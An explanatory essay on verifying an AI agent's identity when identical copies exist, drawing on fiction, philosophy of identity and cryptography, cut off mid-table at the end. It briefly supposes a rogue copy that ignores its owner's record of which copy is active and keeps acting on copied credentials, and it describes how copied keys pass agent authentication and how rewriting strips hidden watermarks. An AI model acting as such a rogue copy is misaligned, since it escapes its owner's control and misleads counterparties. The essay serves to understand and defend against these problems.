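# Can an AI's identity be verified when identical copies exist?

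## Identical machines and what a verifier wants to know

To verify an identity is to establish whom or what one is dealing with. Banks, employers and border guards verify people by things that are hard to duplicate, such as a face, a passport or a private password. An artificial intelligence (AI) system is software, so anyone with full access to it can copy all of it, including any secret it holds. This has become a practical problem because companies now let AI systems carry out transactions with other companies, mostly without a person watching. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a survey of standards and products, describes this practice. When two identical copies make the same request, a verifier has to work out what it can still learn about them and how much of that it needs to know.

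"Little Lost Robot", a 1947 story collected in *I, Robot* (Asimov, 1950), describes an early version of the problem. A technician at a research base in space loses his temper with a robot, Nestor 10, and tells it to lose itself. The robot obeys by hiding on a cargo ship among 62 others of the same model. The general in charge counts 63 robots where he is certain there should be 62, and he cannot tell which is the extra one. The model has no serial numbers, and Nestor 10 has been at the base for only a month, too short a time to show wear. The general needs to find Nestor 10 because ordinary robots may neither harm a human being nor stand by while one comes to harm, but Nestor 10's brain has only the first half of that rule.

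Susan Calvin, the manufacturer's psychologist, first spends five hours asking all 63 robots the same questions. They all deny ever having worked at the base. Her colleague lists the variations in wording and graphs the delays before each answer, and finds nothing outside the normal range. Next she drops a heavy weight towards a seated man, deflecting it at the last moment. Ordinary robots have to rush forward, and Nestor 10, though free to sit still, rushes forward with them ten times out of ten. She repeats the test after telling the robots that deadly electric cables lie in their path, expecting only Nestor 10 to stay in its seat. None of them moves, because one robot had persuaded the others the night before that dying on the way would save nobody.

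Calvin finally identifies Nestor 10 by a difference unrelated to the missing rule. Technicians at the base had taught their robots physics, and Nestor 10 had learned to tell one kind of radiation from another, whereas the ordinary robots could detect radiation but not identify it. Calvin warns all 63 robots that gamma rays, which would destroy them, will lie between them and her, and then has the space filled with harmless infrared. The ordinary robots stay where they are. Nestor 10 recognises the infrared, assumes that the others will rush forward, and takes two steps. Calvin had earlier refused to quiz the robots on gamma rays, because Nestor 10 could have pretended not to know the answers. Her test needed a reaction that Nestor 10 would not think to suppress, and it worked only because the other 62 had not received the same lessons.

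The television series *Star Trek: The Next Generation* has a similar pair in Data, an android officer on a starship, and his double, Lore. Both have a "positronic" brain, a fictional device the writers took from Asimov. The critic Keith DeCandido (2011) recounts in *Star Trek: The Next Generation Rewatch* how Lore drugs Data in the 1988 episode "Datalore", changes clothes with him and walks onto the bridge in his place. The ship doctor's son recognizes Lore because he has a facial twitch and uses contractions such as "don't", which Data supposedly cannot. DeCandido points out that Data had used contractions in earlier episodes, so the clue was less reliable than the writers intended. In the 1990 episode "Brothers", which DeCandido (2012) reviews in the same series, Lore impersonates Data again, and the man who built them both mistakenly installs a chip meant for Data in Lore.

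Both stories concern machines of the same design whose contents differ somewhere, so a patient examiner might find the difference. Software allows a harder case, because an exact copy has no internal difference to find at the moment of copying.

### What a copy contains

Suppose a company uses an AI system, A, to pay its suppliers. A is built around a model, a neural network whose weights are numbers, fixed in training, that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. An instance is one running execution of a model, and many instances can run from the same weights at once. A is also an agent, a system set up to act over time. The company has given the model instructions, a memory of past invoices, tools such as a connection to the bank, and credentials, which are the keys, tokens or certificates that the bank accepts as proof of identity or authority. A's state is everything stored in it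 at one moment, including the weights and credentials.

At noon somebody copies the whole state of A to a second server and starts it there. The copy is B, and the moment of copying is the split. At 12:05 A and B each send the bank a request to pay. B may have been made by the company as a backup or by a thief, and the two requests may not show which.

The more two systems share, the harder they are to tell apart. Architecture, in the first row below, is the layout of a network before training sets its weights.

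| What the two systems share | What can still differ | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Weights, and everything the owner adds to them | Two networks of one design, trained on different data |
| Architecture and weights | Instructions, memory, credentials | Two companies' agents running on the same commercial model |
| Weights, instructions and memory | Credentials | A backup of A on a new server, with newly issued keys |
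| Weights, instructions, memory and credentials | Nothing in the stored state | A and B at noon |

Otsuka and colleagues treat any two deployments of the same weights as one identity at the level of the model, even if different instructions make them behave differently. In careful practice, copies commonly match in everything except their credentials. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (Zhao and Zhao, 2026) describes a procedure for moving an agent between servers. The saved state can refer to secrets without containing them, so the new server supplies its own. If somebody instead copies the agent's directory to two servers, both copies hold the same identifier, and a name or serial number inside the files no longer distinguishes them. Otsuka and colleagues make the same point about model files, packaged software and access keys, which anyone can replicate "with no cryptographic distinction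 between the copies".

The table ranks systems by how few differences an inspection could find between them, but this does not settle whether they are the same agent. Zhao and Zhao define an agent's continuity by its identity record, its memory and its body of code, prompts and tools, each with a traceable history. They treat the model as a replaceable part. In one of their tests, an installed agent kept its memory and the identifiers of its past tasks when it moved from Codex, OpenAI's coding system, to Anthropic's Claude. So by their definition, having the same weights is neither necessary nor sufficient for being the same agent.

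### How a check works

Every check starts with enrolment, in which the verifier records something about a party to check for later. With people, that is something the person is (a fingerprint), has (a phone) or knows (a password). The ship's computer in "Brothers" relies on a trait when it identifies the captain by voice, so Data can pass the check by imitating him. Data then locks the controls with a 54-word code. This second check relies on knowledge, and it works as long as nobody else learns the code.

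Anyone who overhears a password can repeat it. Challenge and response avoids this problem by having the verifier send a new random number each time and accept only an answer that combines that number with the secret. A recording of an earlier answer will therefore not be accepted.

With public-key signatures, the verifier does not need to hold the secret. The agent signs messages with a private key, and the bank checks the signatures with the matching public key. The bank cannot feasibly produce a signature from the public key, so a thief who breaks into its records still cannot pose as the agent. Draft internet standards for AI agents combine the two ideas. In the scheme that Otsuka and colleagues describe, each request carries a new signature over details of that request, including the time and a random number, and a stolen access token is useless without the matching private key.

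Passing such a check shows that whoever sent the request can use the enrolled key. The bank can conclude that the sender is A only if it assumes that nobody else can use the key, and that stopped being true at noon. A longer or cleverer secret would not have helped, because the copying duplicates any secret in A's state. Many organisations break the assumption without any copying. According to figures cited by Otsuka and colleagues, only 21.9% of organisations treat their agents as identities in their own right, while 45.6% run them on shared access keys. A bank that receives a request under a shared key cannot tell two quite different agents apart, let alone two copies of one.

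### Four questions about one request

A single passport check answers several questions about a person at once, because a person has only one body. Software can have identical copies, so those questions can have different answers, and a verifier that asks "is this A?" may mean any of four things.

**Which model is answering?** A customer who pays for a particular model, or a regulator who has approved one, needs to know this. The answer is the same for A and B, but a valid credential does not provide it. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026), which proposes an agent identity system, criticises existing schemes for treating identity as a label that third parties attach, without tying the running program to the model it is supposed to contain.

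**Which instance is answering?** The true answer to this question differs between A and B because they are two processes on two servers. Otsuka and colleagues call the identity of one specific execution on one specific host "workload identity", and they distinguish it from the identity of the model and that of the configured agent.

**Which came first?** A was running before noon and B was not. In "Datalore", Lore was built first but tells the crew that Data was, and Data has to work out the true order. Whether the first is also the original, when the contents are identical, is a further problem. Being first also matters less than one might expect, because the later copy may be the one entitled to act. In Zhao and Zhao's procedure for moving an agent, once the agent is active on the new server, the old one must stay blocked even if it comes back online.

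**Which is authorised?** Somebody outside the system decides what it is authorised to do. For example, the company allows A to pay invoices up to some amount, and the bank agrees to honour that. Otsuka and colleagues call this delegated identity, since it records what a system may do on behalf of a person or organisation. The stored token that expresses the decision is as easy to copy as the rest of A's state, but copying it does not mean the company has authorised a second system.

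A verifier cannot answer any of the four questions by testing behaviour. Developers do test whether an agent keeps to its declared character and commitments, and *Identity Is More Than Recall* (2026) presents a benchmark for this. The paper explicitly excludes proof that two executions belong to the same "security principal", the party to which a security system grants rights. B would do as well as A on such a benchmark. A difference between their answers would prove little, because the same model can respond differently to the same prompt on successive runs.

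The bank, the company and an investigator each need different ones of these answers. At 12:05 the bank needs to know whether each request is authorised, and whether the two requests are one payment sent twice or two separate payments. If both concern the same invoice, the bank must pay only once, and it hardly matters to the bank which server receives the confirmation. The company, as owner, has to shut one instance down, so it needs to know which is which. If it did not make B itself, it also needs to know that B exists, and a bank that sees two correctly signed requests may have no reason to warn it.

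An investigator later asks which instance sent which request, and who started that instance. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026), a study in law and philosophy, divides this task into "thin" and "thick" identification. Thin identification ties each action to a human who can answer for it. If the company made B, both copies' actions are traced to the company, and the investigator may never have to tell the copies apart. If a thief made B, A's actions are traced to the company but B's should be traced to the thief, so confusing the copies puts the blame on the wrong person.

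Thick identification means telling AI agents apart as agents, each with its own stable goals, so that the law can penalise the agent directly. Arbel and colleagues argue for it using the example of human twins, Anna and Betty, where Anna always gets the blame. If Betty does not care about Anna, punishing Anna will never deter Betty, so the law has to treat them as two agents. It has to treat them as one if each is content as long as either gets what she wants, because punishing only one would then achieve nothing. By this reasoning A and B, which have the same goals at noon, might count as a single agent for deterrence, even though the company still has to handle them as two instances. The argument depends on AI agents responding to penalties much as people and firms do, a claim that Arbel and colleagues defend at length and expect some readers to doubt.

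Thin identification still needs evidence, even though it needs no such premise. *How to Count AIs* opens with federal agents asking about an intrusion three months after it happened. By then some of the AI systems involved no longer exist, and nobody claims the one named as taking the decisive step.

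## Which of two identical copies is the original?

Asking whether B is "the same" as A can mean asking about numerical or qualitative identity. Numerical identity is being one and the same thing. *Identity & identities*, an essay on the logic of the term, describes this relation as reflexive (everything is identical to itself), symmetrical (if x is identical to y, then y is identical to x) and transitive (if x is identical to y and y to z, then x is identical to z). It also obeys Leibniz's Law: if x and y are identical, whatever is true of x is true of y. Qualitative identity is being exactly alike. Either relation can hold without the other. A pan that is cold at one time and hot at another, an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Identity Over Time*, is still the same pan, though its qualities have changed. At noon, A and B have the same qualities but are two separate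 things.

The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce introduced a related distinction between types and tokens. The word "noon" has four letters if one counts tokens and two if one counts types. A model, considered as a particular set of weights, is a type, and each running instance is a token of it. If "the weights" means the numbers themselves, it makes no sense to ask which copy is the original, just as no written 7 is the original number 7. The question makes sense only for tokens, such as the files on a particular disk or the process on a particular server.

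Leibniz held that no two things can have exactly the same properties. Black (1952), in *The Identity of Indiscernibles*, attacks this claim in a dialogue. One speaker objects that if two things could be exactly alike, a person might have nine extra hands indistinguishable from the left one, and nobody could ever know. The other replies by describing a universe that contains only two spheres of pure iron, each a mile in diameter, with the same temperature and colour. The spheres share all their qualities, and also all their relations, since each lies at the same distance from a sphere just like itself. Yet there seem to be two of them. A visitor could call one "the sphere on the left", but the visitor would be a third object in a universe that has only two.

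A and B have the same contents, as the spheres do, but A and B are surrounded by other objects. They run on different servers at different network addresses, and an engineer can unplug one and leave the other running. So an observer in the right position can count two systems and refer to each separately. This doesn't settle which of them, if either, is the agent the company was using in the morning.

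### The fission argument

The company called its agent A before noon and still uses that name for the system on the first server. Keeping the name assumes that this system is the original, so for this argument let P be the agent that ran before noon, and let A and B be the two systems that run after noon.

Philosophers developed this argument about people, imagining a surgeon who puts each half of one brain into a different body, so that two patients wake up with the same memories. Ziesche and Yampolskiy write in *The problem of AI identity* that this is only a thought experiment for humans but is easy to carry out with AI systems.

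1. If P's whole state had passed to a single later system, that system would be P.
2. P's whole state passed to A, and it passed equally to B.
3. Whatever would make a single successor identical to P therefore makes both of them identical to P: A = P and B = P.
4. Identity is symmetrical and transitive, so A = P and B = P together give A = B.
5. But A ≠ B. The company can stop A while B runs, and by Leibniz's Law one thing cannot be both stopped and running.

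The last two lines contradict each other, so A and B cannot both be P. Ziesche and Yampolskiy's definition of identity runs into this difficulty. They treat a present AI as identical to a past one if a chain of causes leads from the past AI's state to the present AI's state. They conclude that every replica is identical to the original but that no two replicas are identical to each other. This relation cannot be numerical identity, which is symmetrical and transitive. It works like descent, since two sisters can descend from one grandmother without either descending from the other.

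If the server matters, the argument in the payment example fails, because A stayed on the same server and never stopped running, so it continues P better than B does. But a small change to the example removes this difference. Suppose that at noon the company saves P's state, shuts P down, and starts the saved state on two new servers at the same moment. Both systems then continue P equally well, and the contradiction returns.

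### Three ways out

Derek Parfit argues in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that a later person is identical to an earlier one only if the later person continues the earlier one's memories, intentions and character, and nobody else does. If two people continue them equally well, neither is the earlier person, so step 3 is false. Parfit then argues that this loss of identity matters much less than it seems to. If one continuer would have given a person everything worth wanting in survival, the existence of a second does not take any of that away. What matters in survival can therefore be present without identity, and in two people at once. In the payment case, both A and B offer everything the company valued in P (its memory of invoices and its skill at matching them to orders). But the company has only one bank account, and Parfit's answer does not determine which of the two may draw on it.

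Robert Nozick, in *Philosophical Explanations* (1981), also rejects step 3, but he keeps identity central. On his theory, a later thing is identical to an earlier one if its properties grow out of the earlier thing's properties and no other candidate continues the earlier thing as closely. He imagines a few members of the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers, who flee to Istanbul, keep meeting there, and believe that the rest are dead. They can reasonably claim to be the Vienna Circle until they learn that a larger group has been meeting in America. Similarly, A is P if staying on the same server makes A a closer continuation than B, but an exact tie leaves P with no successor. Uncomfortably, the theory implies that whether B is P can depend on whether somebody has deleted a file on a different machine, even though nothing about B or its history would change. Harold Noonan, in *Personal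 Identity*, objects that whether x and y are identical should depend on x and y alone.

David Lewis, in *Survival and Identity* (1976), accepts every rule of identity but denies that there was only one P. On his view, a person is a series of short-lived stages that stand in the right psychological relations to one another. When a person divides, there are two such series, which share all their stages up to the division. Ziesche and Yampolskiy, who take this view from Noonan under the name "multiple occupancy", compare it to a railway track that forks further along. Applied to the payment agent, the view means that two agents overlapped completely until noon, so each can truthfully claim the morning's payments. Because their histories are equally long, either both are the original or neither is. The drawback is that the number of agents at eleven o'clock depends on whether somebody copies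 the agent at noon. Lewis reduces this problem by allowing people to count persons who share a stage at the time of counting as one, which is how the company counted its agents in the morning.

Parfit, Nozick and Lewis could agree about every event on both servers and still disagree about whether P survived, so a complete recording of those events would not show which of them is right. A bank or an investigator who asks for "the original" has to define the word more precisely.

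### Four meanings of "the original"

People who call one copy the original usually rely on one of four criteria. They may mean the instance that has run on the same hardware without interruption since before the copying (*unbroken physical running*). They may mean the system that existed first and supplied the state from which the other was made (*causal order*). They may mean the present system that carries on most of the earlier one, provided that no rival does so equally (*closest continuation*). Or they may mean the system named by a person entitled to choose (*appointment*).

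The criteria often give the same answer, so they can seem interchangeable. The table applies them to the copying at noon and to two routine operations. In one, the company moves A to a new server and deletes it from the old one. In the other, it restores A from a backup made last week.

| Criterion | A and B after the split | A moved to a new server and deleted from the old one | A restored from last week's backup |
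|---|---|---|---|
| Unbroken physical running | A | Nothing, since the old process has ended | A if it still runs; otherwise nothing |
| Causal order | A | The deleted system | A, whether or not it still runs |
| Closest continuation | A tie on stored state; A if hardware counts too | The moved system | A if it still runs; otherwise the restored system |
| Appointment | Whichever the company names | The moved system, if the company names it | Whichever the company names |

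Companies transfer software between servers all the time, and hardly anyone would conclude that the agent had ceased to exist and a new one had replaced it. This is a reason not to put much weight on the physical process that runs an agent. Ziesche and Yampolskiy hold that neither a change of hardware nor a period switched off affects identity. They compare division to "copy and paste", and restarting a stopped system to "cut and paste". The two operations differ little, because a move usually consists of copying the state and then deleting it at the source. If the deletion fails, the company has accidentally made a second agent.

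Even the causal definition gives an awkward result for the backup. Suppose the company made the backup last Wednesday and restores it today, losing a week. The restored system and yesterday's A both get their state from last Wednesday's A, so by the definition each is identical to it. By transitivity, the restored system would be identical to yesterday's A, although yesterday's A did nothing to cause the restored system's state. The history has divided just as it did at noon, except that one branch started running a week later.

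The company may also have good reasons to choose the system that does worse on every other criterion. People often restore a backup because the latest state has a problem. If an attacker planted false instructions in A's memory on Friday, the company will want last Wednesday's version in charge, even if A is still running and has kept more of its history. The restored agent has no record of the past week's payments. Even if it is clearly entitled to be called A, it may pay those invoices again unless somebody tells it what has been paid.

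### What kind of thing is being copied

So far each "system" has been an agent on one server. That description does not fit many AI systems, and philosophers have recently tried to say what counts as the individual in such cases. Their discussion concerns large language models (LLMs), networks that generate text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or part of a word).

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025), Chalmers argues that users talk to a virtual entity tied to the memory of a conversation, rather than to an abstract model or a piece of hardware. According to *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026), he requires any candidate to process the inputs and produce the outputs, last through a conversation, have coherent apparent beliefs and desires, actually have those beliefs and desires, and form a single unified system. He rejects the model because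 it is an abstract function that does not change during a conversation and behaves very differently across contexts. Hardware does not qualify because an operator may process successive steps of one conversation in New York, Texas and California, while each machine serves many conversations at once.

This counts against physical running as a criterion even before anyone makes a copy. If the company's agent used a commercial model in this way, its computation that morning might have been spread across several machines.

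An obvious fix is to follow the conversation across whatever hardware the operator runs it on. Beckmann and Butlin call one model running one conversation in this way a virtual instance. Chalmers goes further and chooses the "thread", because some services switch models partway through a conversation and the user still seems to be talking to one thing. By his definition, quoted by Congdon (2025) in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, a thread is a series of instances in which each one after the first receives the previous one's conversational history as its own context.

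At noon, P's history goes to two instances, A and B, and both satisfy the definition of a successor. There are then two series, one ending in each instance, that share every step before noon. Lewis described this structure for people. The thread is a good answer to what persists when an operator moves a conversation between machines, but the definition of succession does not make either branch the main one.

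Others dispute whether threads are the right unit. Congdon points out that some models send each token through a different subset of their weights. He also expects, though he has not tested it, that models from two different companies could alternate tokens and still give a coherent reply. He infers that threads, if they exist, exist at the level of single tokens. Beckmann and Butlin report that the philosopher Jonathan Birch is more sceptical and calls the apparent conversational partner an illusion. Birch argues that only a transcript and similar weights connect one step of the computation to the next, which is too little to make a persisting individual.

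Beckmann and Butlin reply that a model computes and stores numbers at every token, encoding what it has extracted from the text so far, and retrieves them at later steps. In Llama 3 70B, an open model they estimate to be less than a twentieth the size of the leading systems, the prediction made at token 101 draws on 64,000 links to earlier tokens (8 attention heads × 80 layers × 100 earlier positions), each carrying 128 numbers. They add that these links remain even when a model sends tokens through different subsets of its weights, because all tokens share the layers that create the links. They therefore prefer the virtual instance to the thread, and accept that a conversation that switches models may involve more than one mind.

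The reply answers Birch well, but it does not help to choose between A and B. Copying P's whole state also copied the stored numbers, and even someone who had copied only the transcript and the weights could have recomputed them, apart from small rounding differences. B therefore has the same internal links to the morning's work as A. Beckmann and Butlin also consider tying the individual to a persona, the stable character that a model adopts. One of their proposals ties it to a model and a persona together. A and B share both, so on that proposal they would seem to be one individual running in two places, and it would be a mistake to search for the original. Beckmann and Butlin allow that no single account may be clearly correct.

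In *Position: Model identity in machine learning is a convention, not a property*, a paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning, Glukhov (2026) takes a similar view of what makes a trained network the same network. Testing can show that two networks differ, but it can never prove that they compute the same function, because they can agree on every input anyone has tried and differ on the next one.

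Internal structure has the opposite problem, since very different sets of weights can compute the same function. In a simple network, swapping two units in a hidden layer, along with their incoming and outgoing connections, leaves the output unchanged for every input. A layer of n units allows n! such orderings, or over 3.6 million for ten units. Glukhov concludes that anyone who calls two systems the same model must state the standard of sameness, whether that is behaviour within some tolerance, structure, or the training process. A compressed version of a model may count as the same by behaviour but not by structure. The choice of standard matters legally because the European Union's AI Act requires information that allows the "identification and traceability of the AI system".

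A and B count as one model by any standard that Glukhov lists. He shows that even "which model is this?" depends on a convention in hard cases, but his argument concerns types, so it does not address which token came first.

### Which criteria evidence can settle

Whether a process has run without interruption on one machine is a matter of fact, and so is the direction of copying. Server logs might show that the process on the first machine started in March and that a file transfer to the second machine finished at noon. An investigator who trusts the logs can conclude that A is the original by both criteria, whatever the company or a thief would prefer. The evidence has to come from outside the two systems, because A and B have the same memories of that morning. If the company instead stopped P and started two systems together from one saved file, neither is the original, because neither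 came first and neither supplied the other's state.

Which system most closely continues P is partly a factual question. An engineer can measure how much of P's memory each system retains and list what each has done since. But to rank the systems, somebody has to decide how much each item counts. If A has processed forty more invoices by evening while B has sat idle, B's state is closer to P's, but A has continued more of P's work. Nozick allowed that people may weigh such features differently, and no further measurement would show whose weighting is correct.

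Appointing a copy as the company's agent is a decision, so evidence cannot show which copy holds the post until someone has made that decision. Once the company has named B as its agent from noon, evidence can establish that it did so, when it did so, and whether the person who signed had the power to choose. That power comes from contracts, company rules and law, so a thief cannot make B the agent by declaring it the original. The company can give B continuation authority, the right to carry on under the agent's name, even though A is older and has never stopped running.

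If the company did not choose before the copying which copy may make payments, the bank cannot find out at 12:05 by examining A and B more closely, so it has to ask the company.

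## Why keys, codes and memories held inside the system cannot tell copies apart

Before turning to the company, the bank could ask A and B for a password, a signature, the total of the March invoices, or a code that changes every thirty seconds. None of these would tell A from B. A system's answers depend on its state, the messages it has received and, if it uses chance, random numbers. A and B have the same state at noon, so both would give the same possible answers to any question, with the same probabilities.

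Cryptographers have made this idea precise. Lanzenberger and Maurer, in *Coupling of Random Systems*, study anything that takes inputs in rounds and returns outputs that may be partly random. They describe such a system by the probability of each output, given all the inputs so far and all the earlier outputs:

p(yᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁)

Here xᵢ is the question in round i and yᵢ is the answer. Two programs with the same probabilities count as one "random system" even if their code differs, and no series of questions can tell them apart. For example, one program might fill in a table of random answers in advance, while another generates each answer when the question is first asked and then stores it.

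A verifier is a procedure that chooses each question in the light of earlier answers and finally accepts or rejects. Its first question has the same chance of drawing any given answer from A as from B, so it reaches each possible second question equally often with either system, and the same holds in every later round. The probability of a complete exchange is the product of the probabilities of its steps, and these are equal for A and B. Adding up all the exchanges that end in acceptance gives:

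Pr[verifier accepts A] = Pr[verifier accepts B]

Even a verifier with unlimited computing power cannot use keys, codes or memories held inside the system to tell A from its identical copy B. A check that accepts A 99 times in 100 accepts B at the same rate, and making the check stricter increases rejections equally for both.

If a verifier questions n identical systems, one of which is the original, any set of answers is equally likely whichever system is the original. The answers therefore don't change each system's chance of being the original. A bank that is already 90% sure which system is A, for other reasons, will still be 90% sure after the interview. If every system starts with the same chance, the verifier picks the original with probability 1/n, which is 1/2 for A and B and 1/63, or about 1.6%, for 63 systems. Susan Calvin did better with her 63 robots only because one of them had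 received different lessons.

Repeating a test doesn't help here, because repetition works by adding up small differences and there are none to add. If the two servers round numbers slightly differently, there is a small difference, and Lanzenberger and Maurer's main theorem applies. They define the advantage, ε, as the largest gap any verifier could achieve between its chances of accepting the two systems. If ε is measured over the whole conversation, the systems can be treated as equal with probability 1 − ε. For example, if ε is 0.02 and the verifier questions one system, equally likely to be A or B, it will identify the system correctly at most 51% of the time. To do even that well, it must know beforehand how the original's server rounds.

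### What the argument assumes

The argument needs four premises, and each can fail separately.

| Premise | How it could fail for A and B |
|---|---|
| The copy is complete | A key stayed behind in a chip, or the company had put a different mark in each copy before handing them out |
| The verifier sees only messages | An engineer traces the two requests to two servers |
| Nothing has changed since the split | A has received an invoice or a new key that B lacks |
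| The verifier consults no outside record | The company keeps a list that names A as the system allowed to pay |

Any method that separates A from B has to make at least one of these premises false. The bank could make the third false by accident. If it questions one system at 12:01, that system gains a memory that the other lacks, and the bank can recognise it later. But the bank still does not know whether that system is the original.

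Being copied leaves no trace in A's state, so the bank cannot discover from A's answers that B exists. *Identity from the Outside* (2026), a framework for AI clones of people's personalities, similarly observes that a saved copy nobody runs does not change an agent's behaviour if the agent doesn't know about it. B remembers working all morning. If asked whether it is the original, it would give the same answer as A, and neither would need to lie.

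*Identity from the Outside* also conjectures that an agent with information about whether people can save, duplicate and reset it will come to behave differently over a long period. Even if that is right, A and B have the same information about this, so it would affect both in the same way.

### Passwords, private keys and memories

B received A's passwords and private keys at noon, along with the rest of A's state. *AgentDID* (2026), an identity scheme for AI agents, relies on private keys. A controller generates the agent's keys and registers an identifier for it, and an issuer checks claims about the agent and issues credentials. The agent then answers challenges from other agents. The scheme is meant to resist attackers who impersonate an existing agent, but B would pass the challenges because it holds A's real key.

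Copying a credential is often easier than copying a whole agent. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) reports that coding agents commonly log in with bearer secrets, which work for anyone who holds them, on any machine. Of 5,205 open-source servers that connect agents to tools and data, 53% relied on fixed keys or access tokens, according to an analysis Ganesan cites. In a 2025 incident, malicious software packages collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines. Ganesan's design keeps the keys in hardware that never releases them, so a copy of the software would not include the keys.

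Zhao and Zhao acknowledge the problem in their procedure for moving an agent between servers. Its safeguards work as long as each copy follows the shared record of which one is active. A rogue copy with working credentials can ignore that record and keep operating until the service it contacts refuses its requests or somebody revokes the credentials. The number of copies can also matter more than which came first. Otsuka and colleagues warn that somebody could inflate a vote or a reputation score by running one agent identity as hundreds of instances, each presenting the same credential.

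Questions about memories can't tell exact copies apart either. Ziesche and Yampolskiy discuss a test that Yampolskiy had proposed for cloned minds, in which the original asks the clone by text about its preferences, secrets and recent dreams. They suggest adapting it for AI by having an examiner question an AI at two different times. The AI passes if the examiner cannot tell the earlier system from the later one. This might expose a poor imitation or a system that has lost part of its memory, but an exact copy would pass because the test only requires it to be indistinguishable. If the bank asks both systems about the morning's invoices, both will answer well.

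### A code that changes with the clock

Many people use an app that shows a new login code every half minute. It might seem that a code which keeps changing would be harder to duplicate than a fixed password. M'Raihi, Machani and colleagues (2011), in *TOTP*, set out the standard way of making these codes, published as RFC 6238. The app and the bank share a secret, K, and both count the time steps that have passed since the start of 1970 in Coordinated Universal Time. With the usual step of 30 seconds, the count is:

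T = (seconds since the start of 1970) / 30, rounded down

Each side then computes:

code = Truncate(HMAC-SHA-1(K, T))

HMAC-SHA-1 combines the secret and the count into a 20-byte value that nobody can feasibly predict without the secret. The Truncate function reduces this value to a few digits that a person can type.

The standard includes worked examples for programmers to check their software against. The example below uses the text 12345678901234567890 as the secret and a time of 59 seconds after the start of 1970. The original document gave this secret for all its examples, but a correction in the RFC Editor's *RFC Errata* (2011) limits it to those using SHA-1. The values below are in hexadecimal, which writes each byte as two characters.

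1. 59 divided by 30 is 1.97, so T = 1.
2. HMAC-SHA-1 of the secret and the number 1 is 75a48a19d4cbe100644e8ac1397eea747a2d33ab, a value that M'Raihi (2005), in *HOTP Algorithm*, prints for the older method on which the time-based one builds.
3. The last character is b, which stands for 11. Skipping 11 bytes and taking the next four gives c1397eea.
4. Setting the first bit to zero gives 41397eea, which is 1,094,287,082 in ordinary decimal notation.
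5. The last eight digits are the code, 94287082.

The calculation uses only the secret and the time, so any system with the same secret and a clock in the same time step gets 94287082 on any server. If A sends the bank a code at 12:05:05 and B sends one at 12:05:20, the codes are identical. If B waits until 12:05:35, its code will be different, but only because a new time step has begun. A would produce the same new code at that moment, and the bank would accept it from either.

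The standard requires each party that proves its identity to have its own secret. Copying A breaks this rule but does not change the calculation. The bank must also refuse a code that it has already accepted in the same time step. If A and B both send their codes between 12:05:00 and 12:05:29, the bank accepts whichever arrives first, which may be B's. The other system can try again within half a minute with the next code. This second rule therefore does not establish which system is A, and it relies on the bank's own record of accepted codes, which is held outside both systems.

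### Random answers, private proofs and hidden secrets

A and B may reply differently to the same question because a language model's answers are partly random, but the bank can't use the difference to tell which is A. Suppose the model begins a certain reply with "Paid" 70% of the time and "Settled" 30% of the time. The bank has two connections open and gets "Paid" on the first and "Settled" on the second. The probability of this result is 0.21 whether A is on the first connection (0.7 × 0.3) or the second (0.3 × 0.7). If the random numbers come from a generator whose starting value was in the copied state, the two replies may even be identical.

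Another suggestion is a zero-knowledge proof, which lets a system show that it holds a valid credential without revealing the credential. This protects A from a dishonest bank or an eavesdropper, because neither learns anything that would let it impersonate A. But whoever made B copied both the credential and the program that constructs the proofs, so B can construct them too. Such proofs could even make the copying harder to notice. One benefit that Otsuka and colleagues list is that verifiers cannot link an agent's separate uses of a credential. If A used its credential at one bank and B used it at another, the banks might be unable to discover that it was the same credential.

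A thief who copies all of a model's weights also copies any secret the developer hid in them, even without knowing where to look. *What Survives Self-Evolution* (2026) tests a related idea, with a secret key hidden in an agent's harness, the code and data surrounding the model. A verifier who knows the key looks for signs of it while the agent plays games. The method detected the key in 114 of 132 copies and gave no false alarms in 6,268 tests against a harness built independently from the same public data.

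This is useful evidence that a harness descends from the owner's, but it does not distinguish one faithful copy from another. A copier can sometimes remove the key by having a model rewrite the harness as a different-looking program with the same behaviour. The key survived 16% of such rewrites by the model gpt-6-luna and 99% of those by a Llama model. A copier who wants to deny having taken the harness has a reason to try this, but one who wants B to pass as A has a reason to leave the harness unchanged.

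### Programs that can run only once

Obfuscation means rewriting a program so that it still works but nobody can understand it. Suppose the company hid A's signing key inside an obfuscated program. Even if a thief couldn't extract the key, he could copy the whole program and run it on the second server, where it would sign B's requests.

Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, in *One-Time Programs* (2008), define a one-time program as one that a user can run on only one input of their choice, and that reveals nothing else about the function it computes. They note that obfuscated programs have no such limit, and that software alone cannot provide one. The user can save a copy before running the program, then run the saved copy on another input. If the program deletes itself or records that it has run, the saved copy is unaffected. The same method would get round any rule stored in A's software that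 let it make only one payment.

Goldwasser and colleagues therefore add a small memory device. It holds two keys, k₀ and k₁, and a switch that nobody can reset. The user sends the device a 0 or a 1. If the switch is off, the device turns it on and returns the matching key. Once the switch is on, the device returns only an error message, so the user never gets the other key.

To build a complete one-time program from such devices, they start with a garbled circuit, which encrypts a program so that running it requires one key for each bit of the input. Each bit has two possible keys, one for 0 and one for 1. If each bit has its own memory device, the user can collect the keys for one complete input but never for two. The user can freely copy and inspect the encrypted software, because a second copy does not come with a second set of devices. The full construction adds protection against users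 who break the rules. It relies on standard cryptographic assumptions and on the devices never leaking an unrequested key.

The paper suggests electronic coins as an application, since nobody could spend a coin twice if the program that produces it runs only once. In the payment example, the company could give its agent a one-time program that authorises a single payment. After the copying, A and B would both have the software, but there would still be only one set of devices. If both systems could reach the devices, the first to use them would make the payment. This would protect the company from a double payment, but the single payment might come from B.

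A cryptography blog post, also called *One-Time Programs* (2022), says that the hardware these proposals require does not exist, which is probably why nobody uses one-time programs. The post describes an attempt to build them with hardware that phones and cloud services already have.

### Several factors at once

Banks often ask people for two or more kinds of proof, such as a password and a code from a phone. Otsuka and colleagues argue that AI agents have no equivalent of what a person is, has or knows, because these all depend on a single body that nobody can clone. Ziesche and Yampolskiy are more hopeful. They propose AI versions of six authentication factors and hold that an AI is the same as an earlier one if it passes all six.

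| Factor | Version for AI | Does copying A's state give it to B? |
|---|---|---|
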